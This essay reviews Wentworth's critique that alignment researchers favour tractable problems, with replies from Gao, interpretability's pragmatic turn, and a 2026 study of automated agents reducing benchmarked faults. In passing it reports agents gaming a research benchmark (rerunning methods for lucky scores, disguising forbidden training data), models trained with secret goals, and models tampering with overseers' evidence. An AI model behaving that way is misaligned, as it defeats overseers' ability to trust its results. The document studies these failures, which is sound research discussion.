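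Wentworth's sympathisers reply that today's models differ too much from the systems they worry about. One thought that the best evidence about minds comes from human introspection, but introspection doesn't correct mistaken theories very well either. The diamond example also shows that researchers who work only where feedback is good will never choose a problem that is hard because the usual feedback fails, unless they can first build a smaller version in which they know the answer.

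### Alice, Bob and Carol

Wentworth gives two explanations of why researchers work on easy problems, and they need different evidence. One is selection, which he illustrates with two imaginary researchers. Alice, a newcomer, works for a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge. He soon gets small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

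Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 60 percent of those working on hard problems leave the field, compared with 10 percent of those working on easy ones. After two years, 8 people are working on hard problems and about 40 on easy ones. Five out of six of those who remain work on easy problems, although nobody changed topic and everyone who left may have been right to leave.

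AI companies can select ideas in the same way. In another of Wentworth's stories, the head of a company racing to build advanced AI consults two safety thinkers. One thinks alignment is far too difficult for a race. The other's view, read generously, might allow racing, so the company adopts a version of it.

The selection explanation is plausible. It resembles what Fujimura found among cancer researchers, who needed problems that a laboratory could finish. Once a topic is crowded, newcomers also have more reasons to join it. But Wentworth himself says that under this model the easy problems could be the right ones. Selection would fill the field with easy problems whether or not they mattered, so a topic's popularity is little evidence for or against its value.

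The other explanation is "flinching away", which happens in an individual researcher's mind. Carol starts working on eliciting latent knowledge and briefly wonders whether anyone could solve it without trusting the sensors. She can't see where to begin, and within seconds she turns back to something easier. She finds a justification only afterwards, for example that an easier version is useful progress, or that future AI systems will solve the rest.

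Several readers did not recognise this description of the field. One asked whether it happens, and thought about 90 percent of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good for the main problem. A later reviewer called Wentworth's post "armchair psychologizing". But another commenter, who had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety, said the vast majority were doing work that was tractable or comfortable. The two estimates are impressions of acquaintances, and may differ because the commenters know different researchers.

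Wentworth replied that researchers seldom insist their work will solve alignment. In his experience, they still believe it is valuable, perhaps as one part of a larger solution. He argued that it is difficult to make a part fit a solution nobody has designed, and that the researchers haven't done the work to show theirs will fit.

He is right about that, but the psychological claim is hard to test. According to Wentworth, people who lose one justification will promptly find another, so he can treat any defence as more flinching. A researcher with a good reason for starting on an easier version of the problem would say the same things as Carol. If that researcher also says openly that the version is easier, this isn't the streetlight effect in the strict sense, because she draws no conclusion about the rest of the problem.

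Following a group of newcomers for several years would help show whether selection or flinching is the main cause. If it is selection, people who start on hard problems should leave or lose their funding more often, whereas if it is flinching, they should stay in the field but change topic early, before they have learned much about the problem. Funders could reduce selection by paying for longer periods without results, although one commenter noted that it is hard to choose whom to fund when good work may produce no results for years.

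Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics PhD and letting them form a largely separate community. He thinks such people see ways to approach the hard problems where others see none. He blames the present situation mainly on recruitment through student clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, replied that only about 20 percent of its recent participants were undergraduates. It listed AI safety student groups last among its main sources of applicants, after personal recommendations, posts on X and several others. This weakens his account of how people enter the field, but not his argument about who stays.

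### Sidelines that turned out to matter

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, agreed that much alignment work is streetlighting but denied that this meant the whole field had gone wrong. According to a later review of the post, he held that in many fields "most work will be crap", partly because of bad incentives, but that a few people do good work anyway.

Gao's example was language models. Many linguists and computer scientists thought early neural networks were only matching surface patterns in language, and that making them bigger was no progress towards real understanding. Some of their criticisms were accurate. But larger networks of the same general kind became the most capable AI systems so far, while approaches that aimed more directly at understanding did worse. Gao says that when the language model GPT-2 came out in 2019, nobody could tell whether its invented news stories were a step towards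 general intelligence or an amusement.

Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but replied that in alignment even the most popular work is poor, so newcomers are likely to copy it. He also thought that people can often tell when a project isn't leading to the hard problems. His test is whether the work would still be relevant if researchers solved the rest of the problem and had to change several things in unpredictable ways to do it. Gao responded that the research behind language models had been unpopular too, and that the paper showing how performance improves with scale had gone almost unnoticed.

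The example shows that experts can misjudge which work is a sideline, but not how often sidelines succeed, because Gao chose a famous success and nobody keeps a list of the failures. The researchers who built language models could also measure how well each model predicted text and see that larger ones did better. Alignment researchers may lack such a reliable measure, because a system that learns to mislead its testers may score better while its behaviour gets worse.

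### Interpretability as a test case

Gao thought interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, was the best candidate for a useful sideline in alignment. Wentworth largely agreed. He thought 90 percent of interpretability work was poor, usually because researchers chose what was easy, but he said the field might plausibly solve the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as he expected.

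Interpretability researchers have made the same criticism of their own field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) discusses "streetlight interpretability" and warns about toy models and cherry-picked tasks. The team included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. Suppose a researcher tries a method on 50 behaviours of a small model and publishes only the three it explains. Each explanation may be correct, but a reader who sees only the paper won't know that the method failed on the other 47.

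Mechanistic interpretability originally aimed to work out a network's computations in full. Neel Nanda, one of the field's founders, leads Google DeepMind's team. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of their interview, Nanda said that the most ambitious version was probably dead, because he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) announced that the team had changed course and would now choose problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, and measure its progress on proxy tasks.

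A proxy task is a test that stands in for the real safety problem. For example, one group could train ten models, each to pursue a secret goal, and another could try to discover the goals from the models' internals. If the second group found six, its method would score 60 percent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends designing a new method only after simple ones have failed. Simple methods include asking the model, reading its written reasoning, or training a small program to recognise a pattern in its internal activity.

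This removes one kind of streetlight effect, because a team that starts from a safety problem is less likely to choose questions that suit its favourite technique. But it could create another. In a talk, Nanda described the proxy tasks as ones his team can test on today's models, which excludes dangers that appear only in more capable systems. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a reply on LessWrong, supports the change of course but warns of Goodhart's law, because a proxy task may drift further from its aim the more researchers optimise it. In the example, researchers might become excellent at finding goals that other researchers planted without getting better at finding goals that arise by accident.

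*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a stronger objection, that a field can't pursue both understanding and scores because work on scores displaces work on understanding. Researchers could test this by recording how much time teams spend on work that has no proxy task. A reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that anyone could plan the most important breakthroughs around their uses, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would change. This is a reason to pay some people to follow their curiosity, but it doesn't help a funder choose them, and most curious people don't make discoveries as important as Newton's.

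In Wentworth's story, Nanda could be Alice, who tried a hard problem and correctly saw that she was getting nowhere, or Carol, who turned away. Alice is the better comparison, because Nanda spent years on the ambitious version and publicly explained why he gave it up. But either way, fewer people are left working on the hard version, as Wentworth predicted.

The change does not seem to have spread through the whole field. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability. Wiblin counted hundreds in mechanistic interpretability as a whole. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still asks when researchers need to analyse a model's mechanisms and when simpler methods are enough.

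### AI agents that reduce measurable failures

If AI systems do alignment research themselves, the tendency to favor measurable problems could grow stronger. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to reduce in other models. The faults included deception, making up facts, following hidden instructions in a document, and sycophancy, defined here as giving way to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and shared their results.

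Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the training had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If a method closed 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third, the ordinary average would be 40 percent but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest benchmark.

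The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and in almost all of the longer conversations in which an automated auditor tried to provoke the fault. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But the methods did not eliminate the faults. In two comparisons on sycophancy, for example, the agents closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

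Chen and colleagues also paid 28 alignment researchers to propose methods, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers covered, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents cost only about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150.

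In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. An AI system can therefore improve the measured behaviour of a somewhat stronger model, at least on faults that someone has already described.

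A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had rerun the same method, hoping for a better score by chance. In a few, it had tried to disguise forbidden training data. None of the 39 attempts became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### What success on scored failures shows

The experiment covers the part of alignment that Wentworth considers easy. Chen and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They chose these faults because benchmarks for them exist, and their example of work that is hard to supervise is eliciting latent knowledge, which is Alice's problem. They also say that their agents have nothing to improve when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

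The value of the result depends on how far it extends beyond the tested faults. Let s be the share of future harm that comes from faults with good benchmarks, f the fraction of that harm that training removes, and t the fraction it removes from everything else. The total reduction is

s × f + (1 − s) × t.

Suppose training removes half of the harm from faults that have benchmarks (f = 0.5). If those faults cause 90 percent of all harm and nothing carries over to other faults, training reduces total harm by 45 percent. If they cause only 10 percent, the reduction is 5 percent. But if training also removes 40 percent of the harm from other faults, the reduction in this second case is 41 percent. Chen and colleagues provide evidence about f, while the argument with Wentworth is mostly about how much of the harm comes from faults with benchmarks (s) and how much the training carries over to other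 faults (t).

One of their results bears on t. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so variety in the tests matters. When they worked on several, it extended to a new benchmark that measured the same fault. A stronger experiment would train a model against nine faults and then measure a tenth. The tenth could get worse, because fixing one fault sometimes worsens another, as the researchers acknowledge. Even if it improved, the experiment would cover only faults that somebody knows how to score.

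*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes the danger of relying on such work where nobody can score it. Automated research might look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, so developers would wrongly believe that they had aligned the next model. The paper argues that this could happen even if the AI systems doing the research were not trying to sabotage it. Citing success on ten benchmarked faults as proof that a model was safe would be a clear case of the streetlight effect.

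Automated work could still help with the hard problems by freeing people to study them. But it could also produce so many measurable improvements that funders lose patience with everything else. Under the search rule, people would move to the hard problems as the easy ones run out, provided that someone has a method with some chance of success there.

### What would change minds

Wentworth's critics would have a much better case if methods developed on today's models also worked on failures that nobody had described when the methods were invented. Researchers could publish a method now and, in two years, test it unchanged on a more capable model, using faults discovered in the meantime. Repeated success would be evidence that work on easier problems transfers, and Wentworth should then give up the claim that most of it won't help.

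Wentworth's view would gain support if a model passed a broad set of alignment tests and then caused serious harm in a way that existing methods couldn't correct. The July break-in at Hugging Face is only partial evidence of this kind. Developers can now test for that behavior, and investigators could reconstruct what happened from the agents' messages, whereas the failure that worries Wentworth would leave no such record.

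Theorists could also support their case by producing something that other researchers use. They would have good evidence if they correctly predicted, before an experiment, some behavior of trained models that simpler reasoning could not have predicted. Progress by the physicists Wentworth wants to recruit would also be good evidence, if funders supported a group of them for several years. If the physicists also found nowhere to begin, that would count against his remedy, though the problems might still be real and decisive.

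An experiment could test his central example more directly. One team would train models to tamper with the evidence their overseers see, and another would try to identify those models without knowing how many there were. Gao listed this general kind of work, in which researchers deliberately create a failure to study it, among the promising approaches. Wentworth answered that it was basically useless for aligning systems much more intelligent than people, though he allowed that some version unlike any he had heard of might help. If he described that version before anyone ran the experiment, both sides would know how a success should change their views.
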